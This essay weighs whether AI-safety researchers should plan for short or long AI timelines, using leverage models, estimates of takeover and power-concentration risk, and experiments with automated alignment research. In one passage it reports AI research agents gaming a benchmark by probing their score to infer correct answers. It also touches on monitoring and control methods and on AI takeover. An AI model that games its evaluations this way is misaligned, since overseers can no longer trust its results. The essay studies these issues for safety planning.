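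The harder problem with waiting is knowing when to stop. In the example, everyone learns in 2033 that the early case hasn't happened. In reality there is no such date, and Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until the events are upon us. Suppose that each year, if AI hasn't arrived yet, it has a 20% chance of arriving. The chance that it arrives within the next three years is then 49%, and after ten years without AI, that chance is still 49%. In that case, a researcher who put off slow work until AI looked unlikely to arrive soon would never begin it.

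Anyone who uses the deferral argument should therefore decide in advance what would make them switch to slow work, or let a few people start it now. The second option is safer for programmes that take ten years or more, because it may be too late to start them once the evidence is clear. This supports having a small group start early, but it doesn't give researchers with urgent, useful projects much reason to join them.

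### If AI turns out to be late after all

Greenblatt's last argument is that planning for short timelines does little damage if AI turns out to arrive late. He expects work aimed at early AI to transfer fairly well to late worlds and to do little harm there, while work aimed at late AI seems in practice to transfer less well to early ones. kuhanj tentatively agrees. One example in kuhanj's post is scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check, which should be useful whenever AI comes. Running for local office as a route to national politics, however, would achieve little if AI came within three years.

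Most of this asymmetry comes from timing. A tool finished in 2027 will still exist in 2045, but a politician who reaches national office in 2045 can't help in 2028. Apart from timing, slow work may transfer better, because a finished theory of agency should apply to both early and late AI, while a tool built for current models may not fit later AI.

How well a safety method carries over to a different kind of AI depends on what the method relies on. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would be useless for an AI that doesn't reason in words. A procedure in which a trusted AI checks another AI's finished code needs only the code, so it might still work after a complete change in how developers build AI. Training methods could also fail to carry over. Forethought contrasts today's models with AI that learns from scratch to win strategy games like StarCraft. A training method that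 relies on a model's understanding of human values would have little to work with in a system like that.

Methods are also more likely to change if transformative AI arrives late. If today's methods lead straight to it, it will probably come early. It could come late because those methods stall and somebody has to find new ones. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a monitoring project keeps half its value if developers still use today's methods and a tenth if they don't. If the overall chance that the methods last were 80%, the project would keep 42% of its value on average. In late worlds that chance might be only 40%, and the project would keep 26%. Anyone estimating how well work on long timelines will transfer should therefore ask what AI will look like if it arrives late, instead of what it will probably look like overall.

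A half-finished theory is worth roughly nothing if AI arrives early, unless AI systems can complete it, so even 26% is better. Greenblatt is therefore probably right that the asymmetry exists, though it may be smaller than he thinks for tools that depend closely on current models. Researchers may transfer best of all. Forethought notes that direct work on short timelines builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer.

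The claim that a mistaken bet does little harm is more doubtful. Ord warns that if years pass without the upheaval people predicted, the public may dismiss their concerns along with their dates. This is mostly a danger for campaigners, since a failed forecast doesn't make a good monitoring tool any worse. One reader of the exchange between Ord and Greenblatt complained that Anthropic and other companies use the possibility that AI is coming soon to justify pushing the frontier forward themselves. Someone who joins a company on that reasoning could shorten timelines, which would do much more harm than wasted research.

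The objection Greenblatt finds most appealing is that perhaps much more effort should go into improving how the future goes if humans keep control of AI, and that this work may have more leverage when timelines are long. He doesn't currently believe either claim, but describes himself as very uncertain about both.

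## The view that the answer depends on the kind of work

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill had reached a conclusion close to the objection that tempted Greenblatt two months before him, in January 2026. The arguments so far mostly compare worlds by how much a researcher could reduce the chance of AI takeover. But a future without a takeover could still be either a thriving civilisation or a dictatorship run by obedient machines. Taylor and MacAskill considered both preventing takeover and improving the future that follows if it is avoided. They concluded that the best timeline to plan for depends on which of these problems a person works on and whether they contribute labour or money.

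In March, Toby Ord also declined to give everyone the same advice, for a simpler reason. A project that takes five years or more might finish too late, but it can still be the best one available to a given person.

### Preventing a takeover and improving what follows

Forethought separates two ways of improving the long-term future. People can make a takeover less likely, or they can make the future better if no takeover happens, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. Let p be the chance of avoiding a takeover. Let v be the value of the future if people do avoid one, on a scale where 0 is the value of a future after a takeover and 1 is the best future anyone could achieve. The expected value of the future is p × v, so

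gain from reducing takeover risk = (increase in p) × v

gain from improving the future = p × (increase in v)

Each kind of work is worth more if the other kind succeeds. Preventing an AI takeover does little good if a tyrant then rules for a thousand years, and a plan for sharing power fairly is useless if AI takes over first.

Suppose a monitoring tool would lower the risk of takeover by 2 percentage points whether AI came early or late. If v is 0.3 in the early world and 0.15 in the late one, the tool is worth 0.006 in the first and 0.003 in the second. Someone who looked only at the risk of takeover would think the tool had equal leverage in both.

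The formulas treat every project as doing one job or the other. Taylor and MacAskill acknowledge that many projects do both.

### Three dates for automated AI research

Forethought compares three worlds, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, AI then improves mainly through better software, which can happen very quickly, and one company or government might get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. In the 2035 world, governments and businesses have had about a decade to get used to AI at least as good as today's, and in the 2045 world they have had about two decades.

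Taylor and MacAskill expect takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, to be slower if it starts later. AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or producing more of them. The faster of these processes will probably be automated earlier, so an early takeoff is likely to be fast. And if every improvement in AI turns out to be difficult, takeoff would be both later and slower.

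Besides giving more warning, a slow takeoff gives people longer to use AI systems that are about as capable as humans and still under control, which could help with whatever problems come up. But longer timelines also make China more likely to be in the lead, and the world spends more years with AI that can help someone engineer a pandemic but can't yet protect everyone from one.

### What a future without takeover is worth

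Taylor and MacAskill each estimated v for the three dates. They assumed that almost all of the expected value comes from the chance of a nearly ideal future, and that reaching one requires four things. First, no group of fewer than twenty people must end up controlling nearly all the world's resources. Second, no other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic, must wipe people out or do lasting damage to civilisation. Third, enough influential people must start with values that would lead somewhere good if they thought them through. Fourth, those people must think them through without locking in a hasty answer, and must be able to make deals with people who want something else.

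Each percentage in the table assumes success in the rows above it.

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough starting values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
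| Good reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published value of v | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's total for 2045 is wrong, because the four percentages multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14. (MacAskill's for 2045 multiply to 0.042, trivially different from the published 0.043.) With the correct total, Taylor's 2035 world is worth 1.75 times as much as the 2045 world, rather than Forethought's 1.93 times. The order of the three dates stays the same.

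Both authors think the medium date is best, partly because the main danger of concentrated power shifts from the United States to China over time. Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive lead at 10% for 2027, 30% for the medium date and 50% for 2045, and the chance that power would then become extremely concentrated at about 50%. Over the same dates, the chance of a decisive American lead falls from 85% to 55% to 35%, and the risk of a coup in the United States if it has such a lead falls from 22% to 10% to 7%. These figures imply a total risk of about 24% for 2027, almost four-fifths of it from the United States. The total is lowest for the medium date, at about 20%, and rises to about 27% for 2045, with roughly nine-tenths of it from China.

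But most of the gap between the 2027 and 2035 worlds comes from the last two factors, starting values and reflection. If Taylor had given 2027 the same percentages as 2035 for both, the 2027 world would have come out only 4% behind. The same change to MacAskill's estimates leaves a gap of 6%. These factors are also the hardest to estimate. Taylor describes the figures for both as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt especially unsure about reflection. He thought that an open society would probably let the best ideas win, but that a state with tight control over information might cope better if AI-made propaganda became overwhelming.

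Taylor and MacAskill acknowledge that their numbers can support only weak conclusions. They initially thought late worlds would probably be best, because early ones looked so chaotic, but changed their minds largely because of China. They warn that a slightly different model, or estimates made on another day, could easily rank the 2027 world highest. They care more about the general point that people should take v into account at all.

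That point depends on what someone values. A person who mainly wants people alive today to survive might give all three worlds nearly the same v, and would then compare only reductions in risk. The two authors' estimates of v differ by a factor of about four, mostly because MacAskill thinks good enough starting values are much less likely. This doesn't change how either author ranks the dates for work on takeover, since only the ratios matter, but it does affect whether to work on takeover at all. If v is about 0.05, preventing a takeover gains much less than if v were 0.25, and there is more room to improve what follows.

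### Researchers, funders and growing resources

v is 29% higher in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world by Taylor's estimates, and 54% higher by MacAskill's. If the two dates are equally likely, someone who could lower the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world should therefore plan for the 2027 world only if they could lower the risk by at least about 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

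Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. If AI comes early, people who already understand the problem will probably be in short supply, since there will be little time to train others. Taylor and MacAskill conclude that work on takeover has the most leverage if timelines are two to ten years, and that direct work is best at the shorter end of that range.

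They favour dates closer to 2035 for funders, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, when new organisations haven't hired anyone yet. With more time, a funder can build up research groups gradually. A slow takeoff might also let the funder pay for AI systems to do research. These would be much easier to scale up than a human workforce, because once an AI system can do a job, the funder can run as many equally skilled copies as the budget allows.

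Resources also grow, because donors can invest their money and researchers can train others and learn from earlier results. If the effective altruism community kept growing by 10–25% a year, it would have two to six times as many resources in 2035 as in 2027, and about 6 to 56 times as many in 2045. This growth isn't guaranteed. Of the $46 billion that donors had committed by 2021, $16.5 billion came from people connected with FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt the following year.

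The same growth also makes each extra contribution matter less. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, the two effects cancel if a donor's fortune and everyone else's spending grow at the same rate. A donor who provides 1% of all the resources that go to a problem still provides 1% after both grow sixfold, and adds exactly as much to the chance of success as before. Growth therefore favours late worlds only for people whose own resources grow faster than the total. A donor with good investments might manage that, though governments may also start spending heavily. A researcher's working year doesn't grow, except through the people the researcher trains, so researchers have another reason to aim earlier than funders do.

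### Work on the quality of the future

According to Forethought, people who work on preventing coups, or on helping the public reason well in a world full of AI, should tentatively plan for timelines of more than ten years. Their work matters only if there is no takeover, and Taylor and MacAskill think a takeover is less likely if AI comes late. They couldn't tell whether this work would also improve v by more in a late world. By 2045, people will have had longer to understand the problems, some of which have been studied in depth for only a few years. But the AI safety community has close ties to today's leading companies, and it would probably have less influence if a government project or a Chinese one were leading by then.

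The strength of this argument depends on how likely a takeover is, and Taylor and MacAskill don't give figures for that. Suppose an optimist thinks the chance of avoiding takeover is 80% if AI comes early and 95% if it comes late. This work then has only 1.19 times as much leverage if AI comes late, and a modest loss of influence would cancel the advantage. For a pessimist whose figures are 10% and 40%, it has four times as much. So the recommendation is much more convincing for people who expect early AI to end in takeover.

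### Ord's case for keeping slow projects

Ord starts from uncertainty about when AI will arrive instead of comparing worlds with short and long timelines. In *Broad Timelines*, he recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for AI arriving soon, because the world would be least ready then. But he also wants people already working on AI to keep some projects that need five or more years to produce results.

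Ord's main example is a book. He allows five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, get it printed and wait for readers to act on it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if there were no risk of its coming too late. Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. Many people have since told him that it inspired them to work on such risks. After writing it, he believed there was no time for another book, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

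In general, suppose a slow project would do m times as much good as the best quick one if it finished in time, and that q is the chance that AI arrives first. The slow project is better if

m × (1 − q) > 1

For the book, m has to be more than 1.25. If the quick project is n times as valuable because AI safety is neglected today, the slow one needs m × (1 − q) > n.

| Chance that AI arrives first | Advantage a slow project needs if n = 1 | Advantage it needs if n = 3 |
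|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 3.75 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 15 times |

Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time once they take timelines into account, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. He made the same guess in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview released in August, saying that about half of the plans that would pay off in the 2030s should give way to quicker ones. He had no data for this guess, which is quite a large concession to people who favour short timelines.

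The advantage m can be large. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ten years ago, Ord had to ask the researcher Allan Dafoe what "AI governance" meant, and the field now employs hundreds of people. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said it isn't unusual for a slower project to offer ten times the impact of the quick alternatives, which would easily make up for a 20% loss.

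But these examples are all projects that succeeded. If one attempt in ten does ten times as much good as the quick alternative and the other nine do nothing, m averages 1 and the slow project is the worse choice. Anyone using Ord's argument therefore also needs to count failed organisations and unread books.

Ord also suspects that people avoid slow projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI arrived just before they finished. He is right that this is a bad way to choose, because the feeling is just as strong whether the chance of being late is 20% or 80%.

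In response to Greenblatt, Ord accepted that short-timeline work has other advantages but denied that they apply to everyone. According to the summary of the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he would prefer people to specialise, so that somebody is preparing for each plausible date without any individual having to prepare for all of them.

### What this means for a slow alignment programme

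Neither position covers in detail this report's opening case, a technical alignment programme that takes ten years or more. Such a programme aims to prevent takeover, so Taylor and MacAskill's general advice would be to plan for the next two to ten years. That advice suits someone who can choose which world to aim at. But a ten-year programme starting in 2027 can't help in the 2027 or 2035 worlds unless somebody can use its partial results, so nearly all its leverage is in the 2045 world, whatever is true of alignment work in general.

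The framework shows how much value such a programme loses by reducing risk late. By Taylor's corrected figures, removing a percentage point of takeover risk in 2045 is worth 57% as much as removing one in 2035, and by MacAskill's a little over 60%. Compared with removing one in 2027, it is worth about 75% as much by Taylor's figures and nearly 100% by MacAskill's. These discounts are small next to the tenfold differences that people claim between projects. By 2045 there may also be less risk left to remove and many more people working to remove it, which is a bigger problem for the slow programme.

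Finishing a bit sooner also brings a large benefit. A programme that starts in 2027 and takes eight years would be ready in time for the 2035 world, which both authors rate most highly, but a ten-year programme would just miss it. Forethought lists new research agendas and researcher training among the things funders can more easily pay for when there is more time. A funder might therefore reasonably support an eight-year programme even though an experienced researcher with urgent work to do should turn down a place on it.

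A theory of alignment could change v as well as p. Taylor thinks people are especially likely to lock in the wrong values hastily if AI comes early, and a good theory might help them avoid that. The theory might also help a dictator build a perfectly loyal army of machines. An estimate that counts only the risk of takeover leaves out both effects.

On Ord's forecast, a programme that takes twelve years has about an even chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives, so it needs to be worth twice as much as the best quick project, or six times as much if neglectedness triples the value of quick work. A successful theory of alignment could plausibly be worth that much, but the programme also has to produce one. Ord's best examples are little help in judging whether it will, because they grew by attracting people, and a technical programme can attract many people and still be wrong. If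 someone could do the work later, the tenfold discount that Ord suggested in 2014 for starting too early would cancel even a tenfold advantage.

When the 80,000 Hours interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised Greenblatt's objections, Ord conceded that AI safety theorists who plan for long timelines may be more likely to pursue unproductive directions. He made an exception for Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who is looking for a fundamentally different approach to alignment with stronger guarantees. Ord thought Bengio had a clear and credible idea, and that it would be a mistake to tell him to drop it for something quicker. By that standard, a slow programme needs both an important question and a definite approach that its researchers can test and, if necessary, replace.

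Ord also described how such a programme could help before it is finished. Suppose governments become willing to delay superintelligence by treaty. If nobody has a credible route to safe AI, governments may think they must either take the risk or give up the benefits forever, and they may take the risk. If Bengio's team has a promising approach by then, a delay looks more attractive, because it could end with people getting the benefits safely. The research would then have helped bring about the delay it needs, although it would have to be far enough along to convince governments before AI arrived.

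## The view that slow research is worth doing even if AI arrives soon

Some researchers think slow work can be worth doing even if governments never agree to the kind of delay Ord describes. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that researchers don't need to know whether AI is 10 or 100 years away to choose a project. Vladimir Nesov accepts that some research would take people decades, but expects AI systems to finish it. Either claim would undermine the second step in the case for long-timeline worlds, that slow research pays off only if AI arrives late enough for someone to finish it.

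### Eighteen months to put an idea to use

Wentworth estimates that engineers could implement, test and deploy the best alignment idea of the day in about 18 months. Wentworth suspects the true figure is under six months, but allows for people's habit of underestimating how long projects take. If takeoff is further away than 18 months, there is still time to look for a better idea, so researchers should work on improving their basic understanding. This advice is the same whether they expect AI in 10 years or 100. The work doesn't have to be theoretical, because experiments and engineering may be the best way to understand more.

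One commenter objected that some research, such as defining agency, produces large benefits only after a long period of work. Wentworth mostly disagreed and called this a crux, arguing that the foundational progress that matters usually comes from solving problems that block many approaches to alignment. Such progress helps several approaches at once, including some that people can use soon. Wentworth's work on abstraction, for instance, began in agent foundations but might also improve tools for looking inside existing models. Wentworth had made the same bet in *The Plan*, expecting even partial progress on fundamentals within two years to be worth far more than extra effort on anything else.

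Whether the timeline matters therefore depends on whether research pays off steadily or all at once. Suppose a steady programme improves the best available idea by 1 unit every year, while a lumpy one adds nothing for ten years and then 30 units at once. Engineers need the last 18 months before takeoff to put the results to use. If takeoff comes in 8 years, the steady programme has produced 6.5 usable units and the lumpy one none. If it comes in 20 years, the totals are 18.5 and 30. A researcher needs a timeline to choose between these two programmes, but not to choose among steady ones. Soares's toy model, in which a 25-year piece of research must be complete before anyone can align AI, is an extreme version of the lumpy programme. Wentworth's work on abstraction may be steady, but one example can't show that most good research is steady.

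The 18-month threshold also matters more than it did in 2022, when Wentworth said most forecasters were very confident that takeoff wouldn't come that soon. Jurkovic now thinks superintelligence could well arrive by early 2028, little more than a year away. Under Wentworth's rule, even a modest chance of that is a reason to start implementing the best current idea.

### Timelines as a clue to what people will have to align

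Daniel Paleka raised the main objection to Wentworth's post, arguing that timelines help predict what the first dangerous AI will look like. Tools for looking inside transformers, the networks behind today's language models, might fail completely on the different designs that become more likely if AI takes more than ten years to arrive.

Wentworth agreed that the design of the first dangerous AI matters a great deal, but thought people should investigate the design directly. In Wentworth's view, the design affects when AI arrives, and not the other way round. Adam Jermyn gave a counterexample in which humanity loses the ability to make computer chips, which delays AI for a reason that has nothing to do with its design. The extra time would let researchers discover more efficient designs that nobody could build today, so the delay would change what people had to align.

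Jermyn's example works, and Paleka's objection doesn't really depend on it. Someone deciding whether to spend two years on tools for transformers can use the correlation between date and design without knowing which causes the other, although direct evidence about the design would be better. But a general theory of agency should depend much less on design than such tools do, so Paleka's objection does little to weaken the case for the slow theoretical work that moonshot advocates have in mind.

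Another commenter, jacob_cannell, thought the time for such theory might already have passed. Other people had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers experimented with aircraft. If AGI is less than ten years away, most of the theory behind it probably exists already, and a new researcher who needs five years to produce anything will be too late to influence it. This is a good reason to doubt that new theory will shape how developers build the first AGI, but a weaker reason to doubt that new theory could help them align it, if Wentworth is right that they could adopt a good idea within 18 months.

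### Handing unfinished theory to AI

Nesov doesn't need research to pay off steadily. People could work on a theory for three years, get nowhere near a practical result, and still have done something useful if AI systems take over from there. The process has five steps:

1. People develop part of a theory and clear up enough confusion to see what is missing.
2. Someone turns the missing part into a question precise enough for an AI system to work on.
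3. Whoever controls the AI system spends computing power on that question.
4. People or software check the answer.
5. Developers use the result in training or designing the next AI system.

Levine's open problem about programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code has already reached the third step. An AI system could work on it today, and software could check the proof. It is less clear how a developer would use the answer.

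Nesov thinks the argument applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, since research on monitoring or interpreting current models could plausibly be useful soon anyway. Even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda gives people something to assign to an AI system. Without one, they have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what is worth studying. The argument doesn't require long timelines to be likely, so someone who is sure AI will arrive in three years could accept it.

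But the human work is worth only what it adds beyond what AI would have done without it. Suppose AI systems have a 30% chance of completing a theory in time if people have started it, and a 25% chance if they haven't. Their work then adds 5 percentage points, not 30. Nesov argues that people can direct AI better along lines of research they already understand well, which is a reason to expect a real difference, but gives no estimate of its size.

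Charbel-Raphaël, who made the most detailed criticism of Nesov's post, guessed that short timelines still make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. Work on theory takes time away from monitoring current systems and from policy. The theory might also be wrong, and handing it to AIs doing alignment research could then entrench the mistake. Charbel-Raphaël suggested that these AIs might do better with less guidance of higher quality, perhaps about method or how to verify results. People who have spent years on theory also have an obvious motive to believe that it will still matter. That suspicion is reasonable but can't settle the question, because the argument has testable consequences, such as that AIs should do better research when people give them a starting point.

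### Who decides what the AI works on

Jurkovic, commenting on Nesov's post, expects the leaders of AI companies to decide how to use AI labour, or to leave the decision to AI agents they trust. If the leaders don't respect a line of research, their agents probably won't pursue it, and the human effort will have been wasted. Jurkovic therefore advises theorists to build credibility and develop a widely accepted account of how their research would reduce risk. Jurkovic also advises them to prepare to supervise AI agents, since there may be a period when agents can run experiments well but can't manage a research programme, and to put off engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering much easier, although such projects can be a good way to earn credibility.

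Wentworth replied that company leaders would hardly matter. Several companies have nearly equal models, and as long as one keeps selling access, theorists can use its models for whatever they like. Lucas Teixeira thought that once AI could automate research, the companies would keep more of their computing power for themselves and outsiders would fall behind. Finishing a theory sooner doesn't help if dangerous AI still arrives first. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling models that had become too useful for cyberwarfare. If progress were accelerating, being 90 days behind might mean using something like GPT-2 while the companies had GPT-4.

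Wentworth is more convincing about getting a theorem proved than about getting it used. An outsider with a subscription can do the third step, but only a company can change how it trains its most capable models. Credibility with the companies therefore matters at the fifth step, even if theorists don't need it earlier. Some mathematicians are moving inside the companies. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that Jacob Tsimerman announced a move into AI safety at a press conference in July 2026, just after winning a Fields Medal.

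### What AI has done for mathematics

In May 2026, *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, by the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, reported that AI tools could write rigorous proofs from a high-level sketch. Nesov had predicted something very close to this, with people supplying the outline and AI the rest. Earlier that year, David Africa had tentatively estimated that AI would automate well-defined theoretical work 6–12 months later than experimental work in machine learning.

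The strongest evidence that AI can speed up slow theoretical work is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude, that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released on 20 November. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function closely connected with the prime numbers, since the nineteenth century. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After this, it is hard to argue that AI can't solve a well-defined theoretical problem because people have made slow progress on it.

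The proof also partly answers a commenter called Haiku, who objected to Nesov's argument on the grounds that the AI people want as a research assistant is itself misaligned and untrustworthy. Nobody had to trust Claude to accept this proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day, after dozens of people had compiled the files and several independent programs had checked the logic. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes a separate check that covered all 175,187 files and found no errors. A dishonest assistant can't get a false theorem past checks like these if the checking software works.

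But those checks verify the proof, and people also had to know that it proved the right statement. Experts had already vetted a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, so the Lean and Mathlib communities could use software to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Alignment theorists often have no vetted statement to compare a theorem with.

People may also need to understand a proof before they can use it. Rubinstein wrote a guide for human readers with the help of AI, and two days after the release it was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Whether people understand the proof doesn't affect whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but an engineer who wanted to apply a theorem about safe agents would have to know whether a real AI system met its assumptions, which could take much longer than checking the proof.

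### What AI has done for alignment research

Some alignment problems already have a clear measure of success, and AI agents have made rapid progress on them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

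When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In one case, they worked out correct answers by changing one guess at a time and checking whether their score went up.

The same experiment offers some support for Nesov. Wen and colleagues found that agents improved faster and reached higher scores if each started with a different research direction. Otherwise, they tended to converge on the same few ideas. The directions were deliberately vague, and in earlier trials the agents did much worse with a list of specific ideas Claude had written in advance. An unfinished research agenda could plausibly supply useful directions like these.

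A later experiment was less encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in AI models, such as deception and flattery. The team also collected 30 ideas for addressing seven of these faults from 28 experienced safety researchers. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The team then started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Starting from the human ideas did not improve the results.

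This is evidence against the claim that AI researchers need a human starting point, but the help it tested was modest, since each idea represented at most eight hours of work. All the agents had also read the existing literature, so even those that chose their own direction were building on years of human research. Chen and colleagues say the comparison doesn't test whether human ideas help in general. Nesov has in mind fields like decision theory, where an agent has much less to read and no benchmark to improve on.

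People seem to matter more when the task is to decide what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents creating benchmarks and found that human researchers still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. Chen's agents, by contrast, started with benchmarks that people had already chosen. Inventing a definition of "goal" is more like creating a benchmark than improving a score on one.

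### Problems that nobody has stated properly

Suppose an AI system proposes that a delivery drone's goal is whatever place it reliably flies to. It then proves a hundred theorems about goals in this sense, and Lean verifies them all. By this definition, Levine's drone with the faulty map has the goal of dropping pizzas on a motorway. Under a better definition, the drone is trying to reach the customer and has a false belief about where the customer lives. A proof checker can't detect that the first definition is bad, because the proofs contain no errors.

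Many problems in agent foundations are at this stage. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an online discussion from the summer of 2026, a commenter described many of them as badly defined or too hard. One example was the counterlogical, a statement about what would follow if a logical truth were false. An AI deciding what to do may need to work out what would happen if its program produced a different output, even though the program can produce only one. Logic alone doesn't define what such a question means. Someone has to decide what would count as a good answer before any human or AI can prove that they have found one.

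In the same discussion, Benson-Tilsen doubted that anyone could direct mathematicians to the parts of alignment that matter, because few people seem inclined to spend years on an unresolved question and keep revising its basic concepts. If explaining the problem to a gifted mathematician doesn't work, explaining it in a prompt may not work either. AI can at least suggest questions. Levine reported that Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems while he was writing *Math for AI safety*, and he has published them for other mathematicians to work on. This helps with the second of Nesov's steps, but somebody still has to judge which problems are important.

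Theorists who use AI every day had seen less acceleration than one might expect from the Riemann proof. In 2026, one of them answered the question *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* by saying that the models were good at finding known facts and very helpful with code, but "almost always useless" for anything new. The same person said it was too early to judge the latest models. That answer came before the November proof and describes one small team, so it is weak evidence about what AI can do now. But it fits the pattern in the experiments, in which AI is strongest when someone else has defined success.

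The most serious difficulty for Nesov's argument is checking the AI's answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones that have no clear test of success. Alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. If developers train AI on human approval of such work, the mistakes that survive will be the ones people are least likely to notice. This could happen even if the AI does not intend to deceive anyone.

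Charbel-Raphaël's worry about flawed theory becomes more serious here. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all conclude the next model is safe. Together they look like strong evidence, but if all ten share one mistaken assumption, they may provide little more evidence than a single paper. That assumption could easily come from a theory that people handed over half-finished. Scientists in other fields often discover such errors when a later experiment fails, but in alignment the failed experiment might be the release of a dangerous AI.

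Bowkis and colleagues also argue that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment than in making AI more capable, since developers can usually measure capabilities directly. AI might therefore speed up its own development much more than it speeds up alignment theory. If so, AI would arrive early, partly because it is so good at research, and the theory would still be unfinished.

### How this changes the value of slow research

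In the first section's invented example, the theory of agency had 0 units of leverage if AI came early and 10 if it came late, while the test of current models had 2 if AI came early and 1 if it came late. If handing the theory to AI preserves a tenth of its value in the early case, as Charbel-Raphaël guesses, the theory has 1 unit there instead of 0. It is then the better choice until the chance of early AI passes 90%, compared with 82% before. If a fifth survives, the theory has 2 units in the early case and is at least as good as the test however likely early AI is. So slow research can be worth doing even if it loses most of its value when AI comes early.

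But if AI can finish the theory quickly, 10 is probably too high a value for the theory in the late world. People there would also have capable AI researchers before transformative AI arrived, and those researchers could do much of the work that someone might otherwise spend the next decade on. If starting now is worth only 3 units in the late world and 1 in the early one, then at the original 70% chance of early AI the theory is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6, slightly less than the test's 1.7. AI's ability to finish the theory quickly makes slow research useful in short-timeline worlds, but it also weakens the argument from serial depth, because the steps no longer have to take human researchers decades.

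Some slow research is still more valuable if timelines are long. A commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that research on ageing needs data about processes that take many years, and AI can't collect those data any faster. The same is true of enhancing human intelligence through embryos. It may also be true of finding the right concepts for alignment, as long as AI is bad at this or people can't check its suggestions.

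This gives a theorist who expects AI soon a reason to reorder a ten-year programme. Another of Nesov's commenters thought it would be most valuable to hand over a way of verifying an approach and evidence about whether it could work. Both are more urgent than long proofs, because AI can increasingly supply those. A theorist working on goals might begin by collecting cases that any acceptable definition must get right, such as the drone with the faulty map. People could then reject a bad definition before an AI system spends a month proving theorems about it.

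## Whether short-timeline worlds can still be saved

Reordering a research programme so that AI can finish it helps only if worlds where AI arrives soon have some chance of ending well. Benson-Tilsen thinks they have almost none, while Greenblatt thinks careful people can improve the odds. A simple model shows how much of the dispute over leverage comes from this disagreement.

### The S-curve of success

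Let P be the chance that people avoid an AI takeover, and let x measure everything that helps them avoid it, including research. In the model,

P = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

On a graph this is an S-curve. It is almost flat where success is very unlikely, steepest where P is 50%, and almost flat again where success is nearly certain. The effect of a little more effort is the slope of the curve:

dP/dx = e^−x / (1 + e^−x)² = P × (1 − P)

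The last step works because 1 − P equals e^−x / (1 + e^−x). One more unit of x therefore raises P by about P(1 − P). The approximation is more accurate for small changes in x, so the table gives the effect of adding a hundredth of a unit.

| Chance of success, P | P(1 − P) | Gain from a hundredth of a unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.01 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 percentage points |
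| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 percentage points |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 percentage points |

The same effort does about 25 times as much good when the chance of a good outcome is 50% as when it is 1%. It does exactly as much good at 10% as at 90%, so people can have plenty of leverage in a world that will probably end badly.

We can compare timelines by multiplying the probability of each by P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success on that timeline. Suppose two researchers give short timelines a 60% chance and long ones 40%. The gloomy researcher puts the chance of success at 5% if AI comes early and 50% if it comes late. The hopeful researcher says 30% and 90%.

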